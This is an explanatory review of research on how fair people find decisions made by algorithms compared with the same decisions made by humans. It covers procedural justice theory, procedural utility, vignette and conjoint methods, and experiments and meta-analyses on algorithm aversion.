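# Perceived fairness and acceptance of decisions made by algorithms versus humans

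## What is perceived fairness, and why would the procedure matter apart from the result?

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or the procedure behind it is. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, first in courts and later in workplaces, tax offices and encounters with the police. Researchers now ask people the same questions about automated decisions, which an algorithm or AI system makes about a person without a human making the final decision. They compare the answers with those about a matching decision made by a human. The difference in perceived fairness is the fairness gap.

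Suppose two equally qualified people apply for the same job, and both receive rejection letters citing too little sales experience. A recruiter read and rejected the first application. A program scored the second and sent the letter without anyone looking at it. If the second applicant feels worse treated than the first, neither the result nor the stated reason can explain the difference.

Both rejections may be accurate, or they may be inaccurate because the applicants do have the experience and the recruiter and the program both missed it. Perceived fairness is separate from accuracy and refers to how fair the two applicants say the rejections were when asked. Acceptance is a person's willingness to choose a decision procedure, use it, comply with it or leave it uncontested. An applicant can think the rejection unfair but let it go because a complaint would be more trouble than the job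 is worth, or think it fair and appeal anyway. Whether the rejection is in fact fair is a moral question that ratings cannot settle.

Computer scientists use "fairness" differently, to mean a property of many decisions taken together. Demographic parity holds when a system gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group, for example when it invites 20 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men to an interview. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, describe another measure, separation (also known as equalized odds), as equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups, so that the system rejects qualified women at the same rate as qualified men. Nobody can check either measure from a single rejection letter. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging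 Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that people judge a system by their own, often incomplete, understanding of how it works, so a system can satisfy a formal measure and still seem unjust to the people it affects. They add that people will not trust or accept such a system, but their paper, a framework still in progress, has no data to test this claim about behaviour.

People may comply with a decision without willingly accepting it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research on fair procedure, reports a survey of Californians who had dealt with the police or the courts. Their acceptance of the outcome was linked to how trustworthy they found the authority (a standardised coefficient of 0.46, where 0 means no link) and how fairly it had treated them (0.32), but hardly at all to the fairness of the outcome (0.09). For compliance, the coefficients were only 0.12,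 0.06 and 0.07. The psychologists who ran the survey, Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo, pointed out that fear of punishment can make people comply. Researchers who measure only compliance may therefore learn little about whether people think a decision is fair.

### Four kinds of justice

Distributive justice is the fairness of a result, and procedural justice is the fairness of the process that produced it. SIOP's *Justice Lecture Notes* (2024), teaching material from an American society of organisational psychologists, illustrate the difference with an applicant who loses a job at a temp agency to a less qualified friend. The applicant can complain about distribution because the friend is less qualified. When it emerges that the woman who made the decision is the friend's aunt and bent the rules for a relative, the applicant can also complain about procedure.

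Organisational psychologists later added a third kind, interactional justice, which is the fairness of the personal treatment people receive. *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice* (Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues, 2001) uses these three kinds. Other researchers divide interactional justice into interpersonal justice, which concerns politeness and respect, and informational justice, which concerns whether people get an adequate and honest explanation. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) organised a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, around these four kinds.

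In the case of the two applicants, the distribution is the same, and so is the information if the letters match word for word, but the procedure differs. Interpersonal treatment may differ too, though people could reasonably disagree about whether a letter that no person wrote can show or withhold respect. MacCoun cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.64 between procedural and distributive judgements. People who dislike the result tend to dislike the procedure, so a researcher studying the procedure has to hold the result fixed.

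### Control, rules and standing

The experimental study of procedure began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who divided control over a dispute into two parts. Process control is control over the presentation of evidence and arguments, and decision control is control over the final ruling. Parties who bargain keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial, they present their own cases but a judge makes the ruling. When an inquisitor both investigates and rules, the parties have neither kind of control.

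Thibaut and Walker found that process control made a procedure seem fairer even to people with no decision control. Later writers speak of voice, the chance to present one's case to the decision-maker. Thibaut and Walker explained their finding by long-term self-interest. People want control over the result, and when they cannot make the decision themselves, arguing their case is the next best way to influence it. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, describe a related argument in which procedure also matters because of results, since people take a fair procedure as evidence that the court has probably found the truth and punished justly.

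In 1978 Thibaut and Walker added that the best procedure depends on the dispute. They thought inquisitorial procedures suited questions of scientific truth and adversarial ones suited conflicts of interest, in which they included all legal cases. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested this with members of the public in three experiments. Participants associated inquisitorial procedures with accuracy and adversarial ones with procedural justice, and they were more willing to see a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure fitted the dispute. But they did not treat all legal cases alike. They saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly a search for truth, and disputes that call for a judgement about someone's conduct as mainly about justice. People may therefore want different things from a decision-maker depending on whether the question seems to be one of fact.

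Neither job applicant had decision control, and both had the same small amount of process control, since each filled in a form. If only control mattered, they should see little difference between the recruiter and the program, unless the first applicant supposes that a recruiter would have been open to argument.

In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria by which people judge a procedure. In *What Is Procedural Justice*, Tyler (1988) turned these criteria into interview questions for 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts.

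| Criterion | What it requires | What Tyler asked, in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment and results across people and over time | Did you fare better or worse than before, than you expected, or than others do? |
| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside influence | Did your race, sex, age or nationality affect your treatment? Did the authorities favour one side? |
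| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | Did the authorities get the information they needed? |
| Correctability | A way to put right unfair or mistaken decisions | Do you know of an agency to which you could have complained? |
| Representation | A part in the process for the people it affects | How much chance did you have to present your case, and how much influence over the decision? |
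| Ethicality | Agreement with general moral standards | Were the authorities polite, and did they show concern for your rights? |

Four earlier studies had found that consistency was the main criterion. In the Chicago study, consistency did not contribute independently to perceived fairness, but seven other criteria did: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance of representation, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. How much each criterion mattered varied with the situation, but not with the kind of person answering. A program that applies one fixed rule to every file is consistent almost by definition, but whether people can be represented and have errors corrected depends on what its owners build around it.

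Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a third theory, the relational account. People depend on groups, but they risk exploitation or exclusion when they let a group's authorities make decisions for them. They therefore look to procedures for three signs of where they stand: the neutrality of the procedure, the trustworthiness of the authority, and their own standing, which they read from politeness and respect. According to Cropanzano and colleagues, the best support for this account comes from studies of group identification, in which relational concerns matter more to people who identify strongly with the group and instrumental concerns matter more to people who identify weakly. On the relational account, the two rejections could differ in perceived fairness even if both applicants believe that the recruiter and the program are equally accurate and equally closed to argument, because a recruiter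 who reads a file has at least given the applicant some of her time.

Robert Folger objected that the control theory and the relational account both reduce fairness to self-interest, the first in material goods and the second in status. He held that many people respect human dignity and want to act accordingly, which would explain why they mind injustice to strangers. MacCoun worries that if a hearing and some courtesy are enough to raise perceived fairness, an authority can supply both and leave an unjust result unchanged.

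### Procedural utility

The economics paper *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) defines procedural utility as "the well-being people gain from living and acting under institutionalized processes", in so far as those processes support a positive sense of self. Utility here means well-being, such as pleasure, pain or satisfaction with life, whereas economists usually infer utility from choices. Procedural utility comes from the process itself, not from its instrumental results. It arises because people have a sense of self, with needs for autonomy (directing one's own actions), relatedness (being a respected member of a group) and competence (being capable and effective).

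Frey and colleagues name two broad factors that can matter to people apart from results. The first is institutions. For example, a constitution that secures free speech may add to citizens' self-worth, whatever else it brings them. The second is interactions, such as whether a tax official treats a taxpayer with respect or suspicion. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, add a third factor, activities that people value or dislike in themselves.

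A pleasant procedure could be counted as just one more outcome. Frey and colleagues agree, if "outcome" means everything a person values, but they reply that economists in practice mean instrumental things, often money. They compare a separate category for procedures with transaction costs, which were always costs but became easier to study once they had a name. This defence is pragmatic, so it holds only if the category helps explain what people feel and do.

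In its simplest form the idea is a sum:

U = u(outcome) + v(procedure)

Here U is a person's total well-being, u the part that comes from the result and v the part that comes from the way of reaching it. Adding the two implies that the procedure is worth the same whatever the result. If v(human) is larger than v(machine), the applicant gains the same amount from having a human decide whether she gets the job or not:

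U(hired, human) − U(hired, machine) = U(rejected, human) − U(rejected, machine) = v(human) − v(machine)

Adding the value of the procedure to the value of the result also implies that an applicant would accept a lower chance of getting the job in exchange for a procedure she prefers. Suppose the job is worth 10 units to her, a rejection 0, and a human decision 1 unit more than an automated one. If she judges each option by its average value, she should prefer the recruiter to the program as long as her chance of being hired is less than ten percentage points lower with the recruiter.

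Frey and colleagues write that outcome and procedure are "not perfectly separable". Litigants mind an unfair procedure most when they lose, which makes v larger after a bad result. But a fair procedure also leaves the loser with nobody else to blame, for which Frey and colleagues cite Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996), among others. In an experiment that Cropanzano and colleagues describe, student workers who lost a desirable job through an unfair process had more confidence in their abilities afterwards than those who lost it through a fair one. The formula therefore needs a third term that depends on outcome and procedure jointly. The two effects can also offset each other. Among British workers, involvement in setting pay raised satisfaction with pay by the same amount for high and low earners.

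A second difficulty is that procedures change the odds of getting a result. An applicant who prefers the recruiter because she expects the program to misread her file is concerned about the result (u), not the procedure itself (v). To isolate v, a researcher has to hold both the result and her beliefs about accuracy fixed, which is hard. A fairness rating doesn't measure v either, since a person can call a procedure unfair and feel no worse for it.

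### How researchers gather the evidence

Much of the research relies on vignette experiments, in which participants judge short written cases that differ in details assigned at random. Half the participants might read that a recruiter rejected a job application and half that a program did, with every other word the same. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the changed words. Thibaut and Walker, who also used imagined conflicts, avoided words like "judge" and "lawyer" so that students would not think of actual courts. Researchers cannot avoid "human" and "algorithm" in the same way, because they are testing the effect of those labels, and participants interpret them using whatever they already believe about computers.

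In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options with several randomly varied features. One hiring procedure might use a human decision-maker, have a 5 per cent error rate and give a reply in two weeks, while another uses an algorithm, has a 3 per cent error rate and gives a reply the next day. From many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices, and so how much accuracy they would give up to have a human decide. This comes close to measuring the exchange rate in the formula, though the choices are still hypothetical.

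In an incentivised laboratory experiment, participants' earnings depend on the decisions they make or receive. Frey and colleagues place such experiments between surveys and real life because they record behaviour, but in an artificial setting. In one of their examples, buyers in an experimental market boycotted sellers who had raised prices, even though the boycotts often failed and were not profitable.

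Field studies follow people with something real at stake. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car accident claims of up to $15,000 to compulsory but non-binding arbitration. According to MacCoun, who took part in the evaluation, cases took longer to close because the share that ended in private settlement fell from 92 to 45 per cent. Litigants used the hearings to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning. In a later study of arbitration in US federal courts, the decision to accept an award was more closely associated with the perceived fairness of the procedure (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). Such decisions are better evidence than interview answers because they have consequences for the people making them. However, the litigants did not receive fair or unfair hearings at random, so the coefficients cannot prove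 that perceived fairness caused them to accept.

Tyler asked respondents how fair the procedures were and how fairly the authorities had treated them, each on a four-point scale from "very fair" to "very unfair". Their answers could reflect outcome favourability, that is, whether they got what they wanted. In Chicago the average correlation between the two was 0.34, so they were related but distinct. The wording of a scale also limits what it can measure. Colquitt (2015) notes that self-report scales tend to measure how far an authority kept the rules of justice, not how far it broke them. To compare studies with scales of different lengths, researchers usually divide the gap in fairness ratings by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the ratings.

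Fairness ratings can also depend on who gives them. A decision subject is the person the decision is about, an observer judges someone else's case, and a user works with the system, like a recruiter who reads its scores. A study participant who reads about "an applicant" is an observer. One who reads "imagine that you applied" is still an observer, but takes the subject's part with no real job at stake, which may distort the ratings. In the New Jersey study, lawyers saw the process as fairer than their clients did, although both groups gave more weight to the quality of treatment than to the money.

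## Do people rate the same decision as less fair when a machine makes it?

Two well-known sets of experiments on how people treat algorithms seem to conflict. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their pay. Some of the forecasts were about how well students would do. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make an estimate, such as how popular a song would become, and then revise it after reading some advice. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

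Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" for preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, and "algorithm appreciation" for giving more weight to an algorithm than to a human. The two findings are compatible, because Logg and her colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. But in both cases participants were using the algorithm for advice, which they could ignore and which benefited them if it was accurate. A job applicant cannot ignore a program that rejects her, and she may care more about getting the job than about the program's accuracy. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) makes a similar point about power. Consumers can decide whether to use an algorithm's output, but workers and citizens find it much harder to refuse a decision that a manager or a government has handed to an algorithm.

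### Experiments with matched decisions

In September 2016, Lee compared matched decisions made by managers and algorithms. Each of her 228 American participants read one short story about a decision affecting a worker, then rated how fair the decision was for the worker, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Two of the four tasks, assigning maintenance work in a factory and scheduling shifts in a café, needed what Lee called mechanical skills. The other two, choosing job applicants for interview and evaluating call-centre staff from recordings, needed human skills such as intuition and recognising emotion in speech.

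| Task | Manager | Algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 (could be chance) |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 (could be chance) |
| Choosing applicants for interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

Lee had predicted the opposite for the last two tasks, expecting people to find the algorithm fairer because they would see more room for human bias there. A few participants mentioned favouritism, but most of those who read about an algorithm doubted that it could recognise a good candidate or understand a tone of voice. The café scores are low in both versions because participants found it unfair that the worker had to come in at a few hours' notice.

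People can also give similar fairness scores for different reasons. In the factory story, participants called the manager fair because assigning work was his job, and the algorithm fair because it was impartial.

Lee's large gaps may have arisen because participants expected the algorithm to make worse decisions. She had asked 21 other people who would do each task better, and they had favoured managers for choosing applicants and evaluating staff. Her main participants had no information about how well either decision-maker performed. They might have objected just as much to an incompetent manager.

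Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, dealt with this by showing people the decision-maker's record. They gave 179 American participants the profiles of ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. After each prediction, they learned whether the applicant had actually repaid. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, all for applicants who repaid after the assessor had predicted they wouldn't. In one version these applicants were two men and two women, and in the other they were all women.

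Participants rated the model's predictions about a third of a standard deviation less fair than identical predictions from the analyst. The ratings hardly differed until the first mistake, which fits what Dietvorst and his colleagues found. Ratings of both then fell, but the model's fell further if the mistakes all affected women. When the mistakes affected both sexes, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though with about 45 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Overall, participants rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model. Two people who had seen the analyst reject every woman made a point of calling the analyst fair.

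The Toronto experiment shows that the label alone can change fairness ratings. It does not quite show that people object to machines for reasons unrelated to accuracy, because participants also rated the model as less accurate than the analyst after seeing identical records with the same four mistakes.

In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) ran a vignette experiment with 3,930 people in Germany, covering four settings and varying who made the final decision. People rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. But when a human made the final decision after an automated recommendation, they rated it just as fair as one in which the human played the dominant part throughout. People therefore objected to a machine making the final decision, but did not seem to mind a computer taking part.

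Other evidence suggests the opposite. Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), in *Who is the fairest of them all?*, asked a representative sample of 958 Dutch adults whether a human or an "artificial intelligence/computer" would make a fairer decision. Of those who gave a clear answer, 54 per cent chose AI and 33 per cent chose humans, while most of the others thought it would depend on the circumstances. However, 30 per cent of the sample gave no clear answer, so only 38 per cent of the whole sample chose AI. The question also did not specify a decision, so respondents supplied their own examples and may have thought of decisions that suit computers. Even so, the survey shows that many people associate computers with fairness when they think about decisions in general.

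*For Me or Against Me?* is harder to reconcile with Lee. In its six experiments, people rated favourable decisions as fairer than unfavourable ones, whether a human or AI made them. But when the decision went against them, they rated AI as fairer than a human because they saw it as unemotional. This difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to bias in AI. Lee's stories about hiring and evaluation did not say whether the worker got a good or bad result, so her participants were judging the method. People may find some comfort in an impersonal decision that goes against them, provided they see no sign of bias. If so, the fairness gap depends on whether the result is favourable as well as on the task, and experiments that leave out the result will miss this.

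### The average and the spread

Three meta-analyses from 2025 show how typical such results are. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 comparisons between AI and humans from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.21, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14).

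On a seven-point scale where ratings typically vary by 1.5 points, a d of −0.21 is about a third of a point. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, use a formula that turns d into a probability:

P = Φ(d / √2)

Here P is the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the machine is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. P would be 50 per cent if the label made no difference, and it is 44 per cent when d is −0.21. It is 41 per cent for fairness in the Toronto experiment and about 5 per cent for Lee's call-centre story. Lee's well-known result is near the extreme of what researchers have found.

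The effect varies widely around this average. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis that Zehnle and colleagues published online, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −1.20 and 0.78, which corresponds to a P of 20 to 71 per cent. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the machine.

The average varied with the AI system's autonomy, the human's expertise and the field. It was −0.28 when the system acted largely on its own, but −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the system had limited autonomy. People preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but did not prefer humans without expertise to AI (0.01). Even when a study presented the AI and the human as performing equally well, the average was −0.23, so doubts about competence probably do not fully explain the preference for humans. The average was −0.45 in law and public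 safety, the field in which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran their experiments on robot judges, and −0.12 in operations and management.

There is less support for Lee's distinction between mechanical and human tasks. The averages for objective and subjective tasks were −0.19 and −0.26, a difference that could be due to chance. These categories don't exactly match Lee's, but the result suggests that Lee's four stories exaggerate how much the type of task matters.

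Li and colleagues pooled 287 comparisons covering more than 119,000 people and found an average effect of −0.15. With other study features held constant, acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower when the AI carried out actions with little human intervention than when it gave advice people could ignore. This supports the distinction between taking advice from an AI and being judged by one, although an AI that acts may be acting on behalf of the person rating it. Acceptance was also 0.20 lower for tasks with a moral side, such as court decisions and hiring.

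Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to settle the dispute over aversion and appreciation with a theory. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personalisation, meaning attention to someone's individual circumstances. Across 163 studies with 82,078 participants, the average effect was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a summary from the business school of one of the researchers, gives the example of skin cancer, where patients may prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI system because they feel their own case needs understanding.

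The theory can also explain both sets of advice experiments. Most people would expect a computer to be good at forecasting which songs will sell, and the forecast doesn't require knowing anything about the person receiving it. Watching an algorithm fail makes it seem less capable, so one of the two conditions is no longer met.

In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues report that the pattern held when they moved the line between high and low capability, removed eight outliers or dropped the weaker studies. They also sorted decisions by how analytical or emotional each was, but found no combination that predicted a preference for AI. The theory still leaves much unexplained. After removing the outliers, they expected 80 per cent of effects to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, even when AI seemed more capable and personalisation unnecessary. One of the four groups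 of studies also showed signs of possible publication bias, which arises when journals prefer some results to others.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Average d | Chance that the machine gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | Consumers' thoughts, feelings and behaviour | −0.21 | 44% |
| Li and colleagues | Attitudes to AI and willingness to use it | −0.15 | 46% |
| Qin and colleagues, AI more capable and personalisation unnecessary | Preference for AI or humans | 0.27 | 58% |
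| Qin and colleagues, all other cases | Preference for AI or humans | −0.50 | 36% |

The meta-analyses are good evidence that people have a small average preference for humans, and that it varies widely, but none of these figures is an estimate of the fairness gap. Qin and colleagues include Lee's experiment and several others on fairness in hiring, but also studies of restaurant robots, self-driving cars and computer-written news. More than a quarter of the comparisons in Zehnle and colleagues' data come from marketing journals, and only four come from law journals. Most participants in such studies were thinking as customers or users, and someone can prefer a human waiter without finding the robot unfair. The individual experiments are still the better guide to the size of the fairness gap.

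### Change over time and study design

The preference for humans has weakened. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average was −0.47 for articles published from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 for 2015 to 2019, and −0.12 for 2020 to 2023. The change was clearest in what people thought of the machine, such as how competent they judged it, where the average went from −0.31 in the late 2010s to 0.02, almost no difference. The averages for feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) remained somewhat negative. People had apparently come to see machines as being as competent as humans, but still liked and chose them a little less.

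Li and colleagues also found acceptance rising, by 0.02 standard deviations for each year of publication, or 0.2 over a decade. But neither team compared the same experiment at different dates. Researchers in 2012 and 2022 chose different tasks and described different systems, so part of the trend may reflect those choices. Neither team estimated a separate trend for fairness. Fairness ratings should have risen with competence ratings if people judge fairness mostly by competence, but there is less reason to expect a rise if they judge it by something like respect.

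Study design also matters, though less clearly than the abstract of *Not all AI is created equal* suggests. The abstract reports that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. In the online analysis, the average effect was closer to zero when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23 for other measures) and when participants had money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22), but chance could account for either difference. In field settings it was slightly further from zero (−0.25 against −0.21 elsewhere). When Li and colleagues held other features constant, they found behaviour 0.27 less favourable to AI than attitudes were. It is therefore uncertain whether people's answers exaggerate or understate how they would act.

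The gap was reliably larger when the same participants judged both a human and a machine (an average of −0.38) than when each participant judged only one (−0.19). Qin and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Seeing the two side by side probably draws attention to what the machine lacks. The smaller figure is likely to be closer to everyday experience, since a real applicant normally meets one decision-maker and never learns what the other would have done. However, a direct comparison doesn't always count against the machine. When the Dutch survey asked people to compare the two, more chose AI.

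### Whose ratings, and of which machines

Nearly all of this evidence comes from imagined cases. Only 7 of the 287 comparisons pooled by Li and colleagues, and 21 of the 440 pooled by Zehnle and colleagues, were from real-world settings. Lee's participants read stories about workers, and those in Toronto watched other people's loan applications, so both groups were observers. Lee defends third-person stories by arguing that people answer more honestly when the question is not about themselves, and cites research in which behaviour in such experiments matched behaviour in real life. That may hold for everyday choices, but it is less certain for someone who needs the loan. Field experiments with people directly affected by the decision, such as job applicants, are still rare.

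The samples are also narrow. Of the comparisons that Li and colleagues pooled, 217 came from the United States, Canada or Britain. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, of which 28 per cent concerned the United States and 8 per cent China. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, which record people's stated views but usually cannot show what caused them.

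Findings about culture conflict, so nobody can simply correct for the missing countries. Li and colleagues found people in English-speaking countries slightly more accepting of AI. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of studies of travellers, found Western tourists more resistant. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, and Zehnle and colleagues found no reliable difference between America, Europe and Asia.

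The age of the studies may matter most. Lee collected her data in 2016, the newest article in Qin and colleagues' list is from 2022, and Zehnle and colleagues' data end in 2023, so most participants had never used a system like ChatGPT when they answered. Lee told her participants that an algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows, and they objected that it would search for keywords, miss a candidate's personality and misunderstand a joke between an employee and a customer. In 2016 these objections fairly described hiring and call-centre software. Current systems can read a whole application and follow a conversation, so the same objections would often be wrong today.

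Better systems should narrow the gap where people object because they think the machine is incompetent. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was almost half a standard deviation higher when people saw the AI as more capable than a human, the largest effect of any feature they examined. Other objections do not depend on how well the system works. One of Lee's participants wrote that an applicant "shouldn't be judged by science or mathematics" and that a human should do the judging.

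## Why do people object to being judged by a machine?

One participant in Lee's experiment objected to judging applicants by mathematics but did not explain what was wrong with it. One possible reason is that numbers leave out something important about an applicant. Applicants may also deserve some attention from a person, or a judge may need feelings to treat them properly. Or the problem may be a decision-maker that pursues a target regardless of the harm it causes.

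Psychologists have tested all of these explanations, usually by varying the decision-maker at random, asking participants what they believe about it and how fair it is, and calculating how much of the gap in fairness ratings the beliefs could account for. The weakness of this calculation, called mediation analysis, is that researchers do not assign the beliefs at random. Someone who dislikes automated decisions for another reason may rate the machine poorly on everything. An experiment that changes the belief itself gives better evidence.

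### Reducing a person to numbers

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) describes how Google's personnel analysts once proposed an algorithm for hiring and promotion decisions. The engineers rejected it, even though management could show that it was more efficient and just as accurate. Newman and colleagues think that people see algorithms as reductionist. People expect an algorithm to turn qualities such as leadership into numbers or leave them out (quantification), and so conclude that it cannot take into account how the facts about a person fit together (decontextualisation). The decision then seems to rest on incomplete information, which would violate Leventhal's accuracy criterion.

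In their first experiment, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen the workers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the managers' decisions 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's 4.21 (d = −0.50). They rated promotions fairer than layoffs, but the gap between managers and the algorithm did not reliably differ between the two. Participants thought that the algorithm gave about as much weight as managers did to quantities such as hours worked, but less to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 against 5.43). On average they guessed that the algorithm considered 7.5 factors and the managers only 6, so they seemed to be bothered by the kind of information it used rather than the amount.

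In a larger experiment, Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The description said that either a human resources team or an algorithm would decide, and it emphasised either quantities, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as leadership. Emphasising quantities lowered perceived fairness from 3.58 to 3.30, and using the algorithm lowered it from 3.52 to 3.35. The two effects added up, so reducing people to numbers seems unfair even when a human team does it, which supports the theory.

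But the employees rated an algorithm that considered leadership as less fair than a team that did so, which suggests that they objected to more than the numbers. Newman and colleagues infer that people doubt an algorithm can put such facts in context even when it has them. The remaining gap could equally come from something other than reductionism. It was also small (d = −0.11), with a 47 per cent chance that a randomly chosen rating of the algorithm would be higher than one of the team. Only about 16 per cent of the employees contacted took part, and they were judging a proposal that the university never introduced.

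Newman and colleagues then tested whether more detail about the scoring would make an evaluation seem fairer. They told 213 students to prepare for a five-minute video interview that could lead to job opportunities. Some learned only that an algorithm or a human professional would score the recording. Others also learned what would count, such as past accomplishments, vocabulary, posture and tone of voice. This detail made the human evaluator seem fairer but not the algorithm, so students who received it rated the algorithm half a standard deviation lower. This fits the idea that people doubt an algorithm can use good information. That idea would also lead one to expect a gap among students given no detail, but there was no reliable gap in that group. Newman and colleagues had chosen a short video because they thought it would seem especially unfair when students knew little about the scoring,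 and that may have hidden the difference.

Adding a little human judgement did not seem to help either. When 189 people read about different ways of setting bonuses, they rated an algorithm much the same whether or not staff could adjust its figures by up to 10 per cent. They also saw a human team that could consult an algorithm as about as fair as a team without one.

### Respect and individual attention

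In another of these experiments, students imagined a performance review and said whether it "would just reduce me to a number". They agreed more when the reviewer was an algorithm. But students could agree because the number would be inaccurate or because it would be insulting, and their answers don't show which.

Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, put more weight on disrespect. They argue that research on evaluation at work has concentrated on whether employees think algorithms are biased. People did perceive bias in evaluations by AI, but they also found them lacking in respect and dignity, which Chun and colleagues consider a crucial risk. They think these evaluations lack individualised consideration, meaning attention to the particular person. This is close to Lind and Tyler's relational account, which holds that people judge their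 standing in a group by how its authorities treat them.

Newman and colleagues offer a different explanation for the same feeling. Someone refused a promotion without all the relevant facts being considered would probably feel disrespected for that reason alone, so the feeling of disrespect may result from apparent inaccuracy. To separate disrespect from inaccuracy, a researcher would need to compare an accurate evaluator that gives nobody individual attention with an attentive one that makes more mistakes.

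Their own data count somewhat against respect as the main cause. On the relational account, respect matters most to people who identify strongly with the group. Yet the gap was smallest among the university employees, who were thinking about their own employer, and several times larger among people reading about a made-up company. This evidence is indirect, and the experiments also differed in wording and in who took part.

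The survey *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* links algorithmic evaluation to lower job satisfaction. Employees' feeling that the organisation did not treat them as whole people accounted for most of this link, and workload accounted for much less. The survey can't show that the algorithm caused the feeling, since an employer that treats its staff coldly may also be quicker to buy the software.

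### A mind that can think and feel

People could deny that a machine is entitled to judge even if it had every relevant fact. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, trace this objection to beliefs about minds. People judge minds on two dimensions, agency (the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions) and experience (the capacity to feel, including pain, fear and compassion). Bigman and Gray asked whether a decision-maker was appropriate, whether it should be the one to decide and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. They averaged the answers into a "permissibility" score, which is closer to acceptance than to perceived fairness.

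In one experiment, 240 people read about parole decisions made by either a committee of experts and community representatives or a supercomputer called CompNet. On a five-point scale of permissibility, they gave the committee an average of 3.42 and CompNet 1.80, a very large difference (d = −1.61). They credited CompNet with moderate agency, the capacity to think and plan (2.73, against 3.88 for the committee), but almost no experience, the capacity to feel (1.20 against 3.70). Each belief accounted for part of the difference in permissibility. The description probably made feelings seem more relevant than usual, because it mentioned the prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony.

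People objected to a machine making the decision even when the result was good. In a medical story, either a doctor or a computer system decided to operate on a paralysed boy, despite a known 5 per cent chance that the surgery would kill him. Participants who read that he died gave the decision an average permissibility rating of 2.81 for the doctor and 1.91 for the system. Among those who read that he recovered, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71. In the recovery version, perceived agency helped to account for the difference, but the machine's lack of feeling did not.

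Bigman and Gray also tried to change how much feeling people saw in the machine. Some participants heard the medical system describe its emotions in an expressive voice, and others heard it deny having any in a flat one. Perceived experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility hardly changed (2.29 to 2.43, which could be chance). Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine is unnerving and that this cancelled out the benefit. The same result would be expected if a lack of feeling were not an important cause of people's objections. Since 1.95 is still low on a five-point scale, few participants can have believed that the system had emotions.

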